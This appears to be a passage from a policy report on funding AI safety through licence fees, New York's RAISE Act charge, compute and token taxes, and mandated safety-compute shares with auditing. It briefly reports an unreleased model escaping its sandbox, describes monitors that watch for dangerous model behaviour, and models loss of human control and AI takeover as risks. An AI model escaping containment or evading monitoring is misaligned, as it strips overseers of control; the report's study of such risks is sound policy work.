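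Hassabis wants substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, so that the body can hire leading technical experts and buy compute for large-scale tests. The money would fund safety testing rather than general safety research. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. This would amount to a licence that any developer could qualify for, so it would create little rent.

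Hassabis doesn't say how the laboratories would divide the cost, or whether they would have to pay while participation was voluntary. If payment were optional, a developer could leave its competitors to pay for a body that made the whole industry look safer. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, as warning that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency with the power from the start to block releases, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

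Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay independent evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This would avoid the need for a public fund. But if developers also chose their evaluators, an evaluator that reported bad results could lose next year's contract. A public body that collected the money and assigned the evaluators would remove that threat, although the FDA and FINRA face other pressures from the firms that pay them.

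### New York's charge for its oversight office

New York has already enacted a charge on frontier developers. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the state's frontier-AI law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The charge, in section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

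These developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying and filing a disclosure statement. They must register with the new oversight office and pay assessments from 1 January 2027, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). This is a registration rather than a licence because the office doesn't have to approve their models.

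The sums are small. The state has budgeted 10.4 million dollars to implement the law, mainly for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If five developers paid equal shares, each would owe about 2.1 million dollars, or 0.4 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the law could cover. The Act doesn't specify whether shares should depend on revenue, the number of models or something else.

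The charge doesn't clearly extend to research. New York has opened a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the oversight office review developers' safety frameworks. The centre is backed by 55 million dollars in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, so the money for independent testing is several times the office's budget and comes from other sources.

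A proposed successor law would cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. If the charge used this wider definition, companies with large research budgets but little revenue would have to contribute.

### Taxes on chips, tokens and shares

Larger taxes on AI are mostly meant for other purposes. The exception is a tax on GPUs, which Charles Jones raised at an economics conference. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) argued that society probably spends too little on reducing existential risk from AI. On his last slide, he asked how to make laboratories take account of the danger they impose on others, and whether to tax GPUs and use the revenue for safety research. He didn't propose a rate or say who would collect the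 tax.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for more research on token taxes. A token is a small piece of text or other data that a model processes, and developers commonly charge by the token. Under a 10 per cent tax, a developer would owe the government 10 cents for each dollar of tokens it billed. Irwin and colleagues want to protect public finances if AI replaces workers whose wages governments now tax. They also want countries without their own AI companies to collect revenue, so the tax would apply where customers use a model, not where the developer runs it.

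Cloud providers would check the developers' token counts. If they couldn't verify a count, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and outside auditors could inspect the system as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two checks don't yet work reliably. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, add that each company defines its own tokens, so the same request can produce different counts on different models.

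Politicians have mostly suggested similar uses for the money. While running for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed a token tax to finance a sovereign wealth fund (a state investment fund). Senator Mark Kelly suggested that AI companies contribute to a fund for workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

Bernie Sanders's proposal is much larger. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that companies with more than 200 million dollars in AI receipts would have to make a one-time transfer of 50 per cent of their equity to a sovereign wealth fund. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start at about 7 trillion dollars and that a yearly payout of 5 per cent would give each American about 1,000 dollars.

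The revenue from Sanders's proposal would go to the public at large, not to safety research. Supporters also want the shares to give the public a say in company decisions, which it could use to demand more safety work. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a government that owns part of a company can't regulate it neutrally. A safety agency would have the same conflict if delaying a dangerous model reduced the value of the public's shares.

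### How a charge changes what a developer sells

A tax on pure profit, meaning profit above the competitive return, takes part of the rent without changing how much a firm wants to sell. If π(q) is the pure profit from selling a quantity q, and the government takes a share t of it, the firm keeps:

(1 − t) × π(q)

The firm does best at the quantity where selling slightly more would no longer raise what it keeps, which means:

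(1 − t) × π′(q) = 0

Here π′(q) is the extra profit from one more unit. As long as t is below 100 per cent, dividing both sides by (1 − t) gives π′(q) = 0, which is also the condition for maximum profit without a tax.

A tax of τ (tau) dollars on each unit reduces the firm's profit from π(q) to π(q) − τq, so the firm increases sales only until π′(q) = τ. It gives up sales that would have earned less than τ dollars each before the tax.

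For example, a licensed developer sells AI services by the chip-hour. It can sell q million chip-hours a year at a price of 13 − 0.1q dollars, and each one costs 3 dollars to provide, including the competitive return on its investment. The government considers a 32 per cent tax on pure profit and a tax of 2 dollars per chip-hour. The developer would keep these amounts:

| Chip-hours sold | No tax | 32% tax on pure profit | $2 tax per chip-hour |
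|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | $210m | $143m | $150m |
| 40 million | $240m | $163m | **$160m** |
| 50 million | **$250m** | **$170m** | $150m |
| 60 million | $240m | $163m | $120m |

Both taxes raise 80 million dollars when the developer chooses its most profitable output. Under the profit tax, it still sells 50 million chip-hours at 8 dollars each, and its owners pay the full 80 million. Under the compute tax, it sells 40 million at 9 dollars each. The owners lose 90 million, and customers lose another 45 million through higher prices and services they no longer buy. The compute tax therefore costs owners and customers 135 million dollars but raises only 80 million. The 55 million difference is a deadweight loss, before counting any harm the tax prevents.

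A levy on revenue falls between the two. At 20 per cent, it would raise about 77 million dollars in this example and reduce sales to about 46 million chip-hours. The developer sells less because the levy is charged on the full price of each chip-hour, with no deduction for the cost of supplying it. If supplying another chip-hour cost nothing, the levy wouldn't change the most profitable output.

Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg Government that his token tax would apply to large companies, not consumers, but those companies could still raise their prices. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, told the same outlet that a special tax on AI would eventually reach consumers. In the example, the developer passes on half of the compute tax. If an open licence had let competitors push the price down to 3 dollars, the same tax would raise it to 5, and customers would pay all of the tax.

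Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers' purchases, to avoid discouraging investment and business use. Their subjects for further research include how much of the tax sellers would pass on to customers and how large the deadweight loss would be.

### The difficulty of taxing only the rent

An ordinary tax on company profits can also take some of the return that investors need. The developer in the opening example earned 300 million dollars a year, of which 200 million was the competitive return. A 40 per cent tax on the remaining 100 million would leave it with 260 million, enough to satisfy its investors. The same tax on the whole 300 million would leave 180 million, too little to attract investment in the next data centre.

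American tax law partly avoids this by letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. At a 21 per cent tax rate, a profitable company that spends 100 dollars on chips saves 21 dollars in tax. The government in effect pays 21 per cent of the cost and later takes 21 per cent of the income, so the tax doesn't change the rate of return on the company's own 79 dollars. A company without taxable profits gets less help because it must wait to use the deduction. Wamhoff and colleagues want to restrict these deductions, which they say favour machines over workers. Restricting them would raise more money but make the tax less like a tax on pure profit.

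Wamhoff and colleagues point out that companies can use accounting methods to report profits in countries with lower taxes. A company can't move its American licence abroad, so a charge tied to the licence may be easier to enforce than a tax on the profits earned under it.

Sanders's equity tax would also avoid this problem, because a shareholder owns part of the company wherever it reports its profits. Managers who want to maximise share value would choose the same output whoever owned the shares. But the tax would take half of everything the company had built, including its competitive return. Investors might invest less if they expected the government to do it again.

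### Fees, levies, auctions and compute taxes compared

The main choices for funding safety bodies differ in what they charge and how much they can raise:

| Instrument | Base | Who probably bears it | Effect on output | Can it lawfully raise more than the regulator costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-recovery user fee | The regulator's costs, divided among firms | Owners if the fee is fixed and licences are capped; customers in the long run if licences are open | None from a fixed fee unless firms leave or stay out | Usually no |
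| Revenue levy | Sales | Owners and customers | Usually a modest fall | Yes, if the legislature allows it |
| Auction of scarce licences | The profits bidders expect | The winners' owners, while customers pay the high prices caused by the cap | None beyond the effect of the cap | Yes, if the legislature allows it |
| Compute tax | Chips or chip-hours | Customers, developers and sometimes chip sellers | A fall in compute use if supply can adjust | Yes, if the legislature allows it |

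The limit on a user fee depends on the law that creates it. New York can recover only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so it couldn't use the charge to build a general research fund. A legislature could let fees cover large-scale testing and safety research by making them part of the regulator's duties. Raising money for unrelated purposes would generally require a tax or an auction that the legislature had authorised.

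Who ends up paying a fixed fee depends on whether the number of licences is capped. If a cap gives each licence holder a large rent, the firms' owners pay the fee. If anyone who meets the standard can get a licence, firms enter only when prices cover the fee, so customers eventually pay it. Splitting the bill equally burdens small developers most. Splitting it in proportion to revenue would be easier on them, but the fee would then act like a small revenue levy.

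An auction is the best fit for a scarce licence, but none of the proposals described above uses one. Developers' bids reveal some of what they expect to earn, so the government doesn't have to guess. In the earlier example of four capped licences, each worth about 614 million dollars over ten years, an auction with enough competition could raise nearly 2.5 billion dollars.

An auction can also avoid much of the conflict between collecting the rent and giving firms a valuable licence to protect. A yearly charge of 60 million would raise 369 million per licence in today's money, but it would leave the holder with only 246 million in future rents to lose. An auction would raise more money and give the firm a stronger reason to be careful. The winner pays upfront and can't recover the money, so it still has the full 614 million in future rents to lose if it cuts corners and the regulator revokes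 the licence.

This works only if the winner paid mostly with its own money. A firm that borrowed heavily would owe much of its future rent to lenders, and its owners might take bigger risks because they had little left to lose. The highest bidder may also be the developer that expects to spend the least on safety. The government could reduce that danger by admitting only bidders that had passed a safety review. The government would still have a financial reason to keep licences scarce, since each extra licence would lower the price of the others.

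Who bears a compute tax depends on how quickly manufacturers can produce more chips. If supply can't grow and a chip-hour sells for 3 dollars, a worldwide tax of 30 cents per chip-hour won't make buyers willing to pay more than 3 dollars in total. Sellers have to cut their price to 2.70 dollars, so the tax takes some of their rent without reducing total compute use. If only one country imposes the tax, sellers can send their chips elsewhere, and that country's developers and customers bear most of it.

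### When a government wants developers to use less compute

The fall in output from the compute tax is a loss only if that output was worth having. If compute use puts other people at risk, developers use too much of it because they don't pay for that risk. In a competitive market, a tax equal to the expected harm can correct this overuse. Jones was asking about both this effect and the revenue.

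The right tax is lower when a developer already has market power. Suppose each chip-hour in the example causes 6 dollars of expected harm to people outside the market, bringing its full cost to 9 dollars. Customers value only 40 million chip-hours at that much or more. A competitive industry would need a tax of 6 dollars to reduce sales to 40 million. The licensed developer needs a tax of only 2 dollars because it already restricts sales to keep its price high.

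If the expected harm were 5 dollars, the developer would sell the right amount without any tax. If it were 3 dollars, the developer would already be selling too little, and a compute tax would reduce sales further. Capping licences and taxing compute both reduce sales, so a government that does both needs evidence that the harm is large enough to justify the combined reduction.

The harm also varies from one chip-hour to another. Training a new frontier model may create far more risk than running an old one for customer service, while safety research may reduce risk. A tax on every GPU would charge all three alike. A tax on training runs above a threshold would match the risk more closely. It could include a refund for safety research if officials could identify that research.

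Irwin and colleagues' token tax would be poorly suited to this purpose because it covers neither training nor a developer's internal use of its models. They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations partly because operations are an unstable measure of a model's economic value. If a developer halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations falls by half, while a token tax stays the same. Tokens are therefore a steadier source of revenue, but that doesn't make them a better measure of catastrophic risk.

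More expensive compute may not make a race safer, either. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, it does so only if safety gets harder to achieve fast enough as systems become more powerful. Otherwise, the tax could increase the chance of disaster even as it reduced compute use.

A tax that reduces compute use can also leave a safety fund short of money. In the example, a tax of 5 dollars per chip-hour would raise the maximum, 125 million dollars. At 8 dollars, the developer would sell only 10 million chip-hours and the tax would raise 80 million, the same as at 2 dollars. A government that wanted a large reduction would do better to set the tax according to the harm and fund its safety bodies from fees or licence auctions, so that their budgets didn't depend on developers using the compute it wanted them to give up.

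## The case for requiring compute for safety research instead of money

A safety fund can have plenty of money and still be unable to get its researchers the compute or model access they need. Some experiments on the most capable models use thousands of chips, and some need a model that its developer hasn't released. A government could therefore require companies to devote a share of their compute to safety research as a condition of a licence to develop frontier systems. The state would collect no money, and developers would free up the compute by serving fewer customers or by slowing their capability research, which would delay new models.

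### Why a grant may not buy enough compute

Compute is scarce even for large buyers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic said in the October filing for its stock-market listing, which Gan cites, that demand for compute had historically exceeded available capacity, and that it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before using it. A research group that wins a grant this year has to find chips that larger buyers haven't already reserved.

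A grant also loses value when the price of compute rises. At 3 dollars per chip-hour, a fund of 15 million dollars buys 5 million chip-hours. At 5 dollars it buys 3 million, and if manufacturers can't produce more chips, the fund's own purchases push the price up further. A developer that must set aside 5 per cent of its 100 million chip-hours supplies 5 million at either price. If the developer's stock of chips doubles, the researchers' allocation doubles too, without a legislature having to vote for a bigger budget.

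Compute inside a frontier company can also come with access that isn't for sale. A university group with a large grant can study published models, but it can't run experiments on a model still in training unless the developer agrees. The duty to provide compute could include that access. Otherwise, outside researchers would receive only chip-hours, which they could in principle have bought.

The duty works well as a licence condition because the developer can pay for it out of the rent. The favoured developer in the earlier example gained 100 million dollars a year from its discount. Giving up 5 per cent of its chip-hours would cost it at most 15 million dollars, so it would keep most of the gain. If every licence holder has the same duty, none of them loses customers to a competitor that does less safety work.

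The usual economic objection is that cash is more flexible. A group that receives 5 million chip-hours may not have the engineers to use them. With 15 million dollars, it could hire the engineers and buy fewer hours. Compute also can't be used to pay the inspectors who enforce the duty. And the services that customers lose because of the duty are easy to overlook, since they don't appear in a public budget. The case for compute over money is therefore strongest when buyers can't get chips at the listed price, or when the research needs access that a developer wouldn't sell. It is weak for a testing institute that spends most of its budget on salaries.

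### How safety compute lowers risk in Gan's model

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* works out what such a duty could achieve and who should bear it. The model follows one laboratory through a "takeoff period", from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. At the start, the laboratory allocates 50 per cent of its compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. With those shares, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months, so with a constant 5 per cent share, safety research has eight times as much compute by the end.

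The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard, meaning the chance per month that this happens if it hasn't happened yet, is:

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

h is the danger of operating a model of a given capability for a month, k is the danger of each gain in capability, and v is the speed at which capability rises. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard in every later month. Slower research adds months of exposure to h but doesn't change the danger from each gain in capability. It also gives S more time to grow before the laboratory reaches the most dangerous capability levels.

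If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At the starting shares, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 per cent. If safety knowledge halved every month's hazard, H would be 0.69 and the probability 50 per cent.

Half of the laboratory's safety learning in the model needs no dedicated compute, because researchers also learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s:

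speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 5%)

Doubling the safety share to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator limits how much customers may lose, in Gan's main case to 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers and the new shares stay constant, the safety share can rise from 5 to 14.77 per cent, while the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but a smaller part of its value, because the model assumes they give up the least valuable uses first. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 per cent.

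Changing the timing lowers it further at the same cost to customers:

| How the laboratory uses its compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Starting shares | 75.0% |
| 14.77% for safety throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for safety at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Safety share adjusted in twelve steps | 51.0% |

Under the twelve-step rule, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share returns to 5 per cent once capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early safety knowledge protects against everything that comes later. Customers also lose less when compute is diverted early, since the models are weaker and the laboratory has fewer chips. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the same kind of rule reduces it to 14 per cent. If the limit on customers' losses is tripled to 34.5 per cent of their services, the twelve-step rule reduces the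 chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 36.

As in Gan's racing model, the 75 per cent and the 18 months come from an example by the AI Futures Project, so these percentages aren't estimates of the real danger. In the same example, strict safety rules could reduce the risk to 40 per cent, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would have that effect. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well. When Gan makes it a quarter as productive and leaves the dangers unchanged, the chance of catastrophe starts at 97.9 per cent, and raising the safety share to 14.5 per cent reduces it only to 96.8 per cent.

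The model also assumes that the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute, and that the laboratory obeys and has no aims of its own. It represents a competitor only as a 12-month limit on how far the laboratory may fall behind schedule. The exact risk figures affect the percentages more than they affect the result about timing. If safety research reduces later dangers at all, that is a reason to do it early, unless it becomes much more productive as models improve.

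### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

A laboratory can also take the extra safety compute from capability research. In Gan's main case, this cuts the hazard by 25 per cent more than taking the same amount from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. But each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about 0.11 months, or just over three days, and customers wait longer for the best models.

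How much that delay matters depends on whether the research chips can serve customers once the research is finished. If all of them can, the customers' share of compute jumps to 95 per cent at that point, and every month of delay matters a lot. If the laboratory built chips suitable only for training, the customers' share stays at 45 per cent and delay matters much less.

Gan's break-even point is a 63.5 per cent customer share of compute after the takeoff period. Above that share, taking safety compute from customers loses fewer services for the same hazard reduction than taking it from capability research, and below it the reverse is true. If the customers' final share is 95 per cent, each unit of lost services reduces the hazard by 0.084 units when the compute comes from customers and by 0.062 when it comes from research. If their final share is 45 per cent, the figure for research rises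 to 0.111 and the figure for customers stays at 0.084. The break-even point is a test for choosing where to take safety compute from, not a share that a law should reserve for anyone.

The break-even customer share depends heavily on the assumptions. Tripling the limit on lost services raises it to 106.5 per cent, which no actual share can reach, so capability research is then always the better source of compute. A different assumption about how quickly extra compute becomes less useful to customers lowers it to 42.9 per cent, and the compute should then come from customers in both cases.

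Where safety compute should come from also depends on how much compute already goes to capability research. If research takes more than 64 per cent, a small cut delays it so little that safety compute should come from research, however much compute customers could use afterwards. Anthropic's filing shows that at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was for paying customers, so at least 73 per cent was for other purposes. Gan concludes from these accounts that safety compute should come from capability research. However, the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could still be below 64 per cent. In 2025, the share for other purposes was at least 62 per cent, just under the 64 per cent threshold.

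A law that required only a minimum safety share would let the developer, which also has to worry about its competitors, decide whether the safety compute comes out of capability research. In Gan's racing model, a higher safety share reduced the danger much more when a common rule also limited capability research. A government that wants the compute to come out of capability research therefore probably has to cap that research directly.

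### Disclosing and auditing the use of compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposed both kinds of rule. It suggested that developers use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, a tenth of the share in Gan's starting case.

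Neither rule works unless someone can check how developers use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development, including plans that don't mention compute, needs regular disclosures of how compute is allocated, checked by outside auditors. For example, if a developer must finish a safety test before it starts a training run, the auditor has to know what all of its data centres are doing in the meantime. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future.

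A more detailed plan followed on 17 November. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company would prepare such a disclosure:

- It records every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip, the person responsible and the purpose.
- It converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.
- AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and the company estimates how much compute stood idle.
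- It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability research.

An outside auditor verifies the result. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks California already requires and later move to financial disclosures, which carry real liability.

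The second half of the plan is a cap on capability research. In the plan's illustration, a company that uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research cuts that share to 19 per cent. The share for customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share for research that doesn't advance capability rises from 4 to 11 per cent. Most of the compute that the cap frees would go to paying customers. This makes the cap easier for companies to afford, but a government that mainly wanted more safety research would also need to set a minimum share for it.

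In a blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI research. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the time to prepare stricter rules. They published the plan quickly and say they aren't very confident in any of its details.

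They also consider their basic auditing method too weak for a company with strong reasons to misreport. They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with additional safeguards, but nobody has yet tested that figure on a company under a binding cap. If it means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, auditors could tell whether capability research had fallen from 64 to 15 per cent. The audits would be a poor way to enforce a 5 per cent minimum for safety research, because the error would be larger than the minimum.

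Anthropic has already let an outside nonprofit, METR, see much of its internal data. METR, which evaluates AI models, interviewed Anthropic's staff, looked at benchmark scores for unreleased models, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic invited the review but redacted much of the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A compute auditor would face the same conflict between protecting secrets and letting others check the work, and a licensing law would have to settle who decides what stays secret.

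A duty could also take effect only when the danger reached a set level. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research that poses severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers or to safer kinds of research. Waiting for a threshold would divert fewer resources if the danger never appeared, but it would lose some of the benefit if safety research is most valuable early in the takeoff period, as in Gan's model.

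### Why safety research is hard to tell from capability research

Much research improves both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Researchers worked on the method partly to make AI systems do what people intend, but it also helped turn language models into products people would pay for. An auditor reviewing such a project in progress couldn't have classified it as purely safety or purely capability research.

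The auditor also knows less than the company. Two jobs may use similar code and data, and only the people who designed them may know what each is meant to find out. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate them.

Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also improves safety. That definition is cautious for a cap, but it would cause problems as the basis for a minimum safety share, because a company would get no credit for a project that made its models both safer and more useful. Researchers might then choose topics because they had no commercial use, and some of the best safety work could be left out.

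The August proposal avoids classifying the research. A developer could use its safety compute for anything, as long as it published the results and, with some exceptions, the code. It would have little reason to use that compute to make its models more powerful, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors.

A company that has to publish the code from its safety experiments won't want to include valuable production methods in them. It may run the experiments on simpler systems, and the results may then not apply to the models it sells. The AI Futures Project would exempt some code from publication in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and would let safety researchers ask auditors for permission, case by case, to keep more of their work private. It would start with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent, so that little would be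 lost if all of it went to capability research. It would raise the minimum to about 25 per cent once the arrangement worked.

That sequence conflicts with Gan's result that the safety share should be highest at the start. A cautious regulator would have a small safety programme during the months when it could do the most good. The only way to avoid this would be to test the audits before AI research became highly automated, so that a large share was practical when the dangerous period began.

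Gan also calculates how much the confusion could raise the chance of catastrophe. In one case, each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes the same ratio when it treats 25 per cent for safety as adding the equivalent of 5 per cent to capability research. A regulator that doesn't know about this overlap chooses a rule that leaves the chance of catastrophe 5.4 percentage points higher than necessary. In the ten cases without overlap, not knowing how well safety research works adds at most 0.15 points under the same limit on lost services. By this measure, finding out how much safety work also advances capability matters more than finding out exactly how productive that work is.

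### What developers have promised and what they report

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised this work 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

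OpenAI later said it had always intended the 20 per cent for safety work across the whole company and was keeping the commitment. The pledge came with no audit, so people outside OpenAI couldn't check this.

OpenAI's pledge applied to the compute it had in 2023, so a developer could keep such a promise and still use only a small share of its compute for safety. If a company's total compute doubled every year, a fifth of its original stock would be only 2.5 per cent of the total three years later. A legal duty would have to apply to the compute a developer currently uses.

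*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes the compute used by the company's new monitoring. At that rate, a monitored job that used 100 chip-hours now takes about 120. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 per cent applies only to the model activity OpenAI monitors and varies a great deal with the task, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's chips used for safety research.

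The extra compute runs detectors and AI agents that look for dangerous behaviour. These may prevent an accident but don't necessarily teach anyone how to build a safer model. A law would therefore have to specify whether monitoring counts towards the duty. If monitoring counted, a developer could meet much of a 25 per cent minimum with work it already needed to do to operate its models.

Anthropic has published figures showing that safety actually received about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to Globes (2026), in *אנתרופיק מציגה*. The share was about 12 per cent within the research led by AI systems. Anthropic proposed tracking compute in this way as one of three measures that other developers could adopt, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

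The 6 per cent figure is rough. Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels, and that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and doesn't normally assess it by individual job. It is also a share of research compute, not total compute. If research took 73 per cent of the company's compute, safety would have received about 4.4 per cent of the total, close to the 5 per cent in Gan's starting case.

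The various percentages are easy to misread because they refer to different quantities:

| Figure | Size | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% extra | The model activity that OpenAI monitors |
| Anthropic's safety research, one week in July 2026 | About 6% | Compute for AI research and development |
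| Gan's constant safety share | 14.77% | All of the laboratory's compute |
| AI Futures Project's proposed minimum | 25% | All of the developer's compute |

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called in 2024 for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 per cent is far below that, even allowing for the difference between compute and money. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 won't close the gap by itself because, as Gan points out, it doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research.

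Compute shares also miss part of what safety costs developers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. A company that delays a model for two months to fix a fault may give up more revenue than one that runs a large safety programme and releases everything on schedule. A duty that counted only chip-hours would give the first company no credit for the delay.

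### Public compute for researchers outside the companies

A government can also provide the compute itself. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply for time on public supercomputers or for computing resources that companies have donated. The pilot's first priorities included health care and the environment as well as safe and trustworthy AI, so its total size is a poor measure of how much compute safety researchers receive.

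California's S.B. 53 also provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and its work depends on money from the state budget. The cluster is meant to support safe, ethical and equitable AI and to widen access to compute, but the law doesn't reserve a share of it for safety research.

The United Kingdom's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips as part of the national AI Research Resource. It can supply about 48 million chip-hours a year, roughly half of what the developer in the earlier example uses. Researchers in many fields compete for this time. The government has promised its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, priority access to national computing facilities. The institute's Alignment Project also offers outside researchers grants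 and cloud computing for work on keeping AI systems under control.

A mandated share could be much larger than these programmes. If a developer with 500,000 comparable chips had to give outside researchers 5 per cent of its compute, they could use 25,000 chips, more than four times as many as the machine in Bristol has. But they would depend on a company whose products they might criticise. Researchers using a public machine don't have that problem, although they usually can't study unreleased models.

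The AI Futures Project would let developers meet their safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofit research groups. This would get compute to outsiders quickly, but each developer could choose the groups least likely to embarrass it. A licensing law could instead require developers to give the chip-hours and model access to a public body, such as a testing institute, which would decide which researchers received them.

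## The case against creating the rents

A government must create a rent, or let an existing one continue, before it can leave the rent with developers, tax it or take it as compute. Critics object to that step, arguing that a rent makes firms waste money trying to win it and keeps out rivals who would have lowered prices. Once the government takes a share, it also has a reason to protect the firms that pay.

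In the earlier example, a 32 per cent tax on the licensed developer's pure profit raised 80 million dollars a year. Under open competition, customers would buy twice as many chip-hours each year, and they would value the extra 50 million chip-hours at 125 million dollars more than the cost of providing them. If the government restricted licences only to raise this revenue, it would destroy 125 million dollars of value a year to collect 80 million.

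The objection is weaker if the government needs to restrict licences anyway, or if AI services put other people at enough risk to justify lower sales. Critics therefore object mainly to creating rents to fund safety work, and less to taxing rents that exist for other reasons.

### What firms spend to win a rent

Economists used to count only the lost output as the cost of a monopoly. Gordon Tullock argued in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) that they had left out what people spend to obtain the profit. He compared this spending to the costs of theft. A burglar who takes 100 dollars only moves the money, but burglars also buy tools, householders buy locks and cities pay for police. Similarly, a firm that wants a valuable licence hires lobbyists and lawyers, and its rivals hire their own. Anne Krueger named this behaviour rent-seeking in a 1974 paper that also estimated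 the rents from import licences in India and Turkey.

In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), Tullock modelled the competition as a lottery in which every dollar buys one ticket. If a firm spends x and all the firms together spend X, its chance of winning is x ÷ X. For a rent of R, its expected gain is:

R × x ÷ X − x

The firm keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings:

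R × (X − x) ÷ X² = 1

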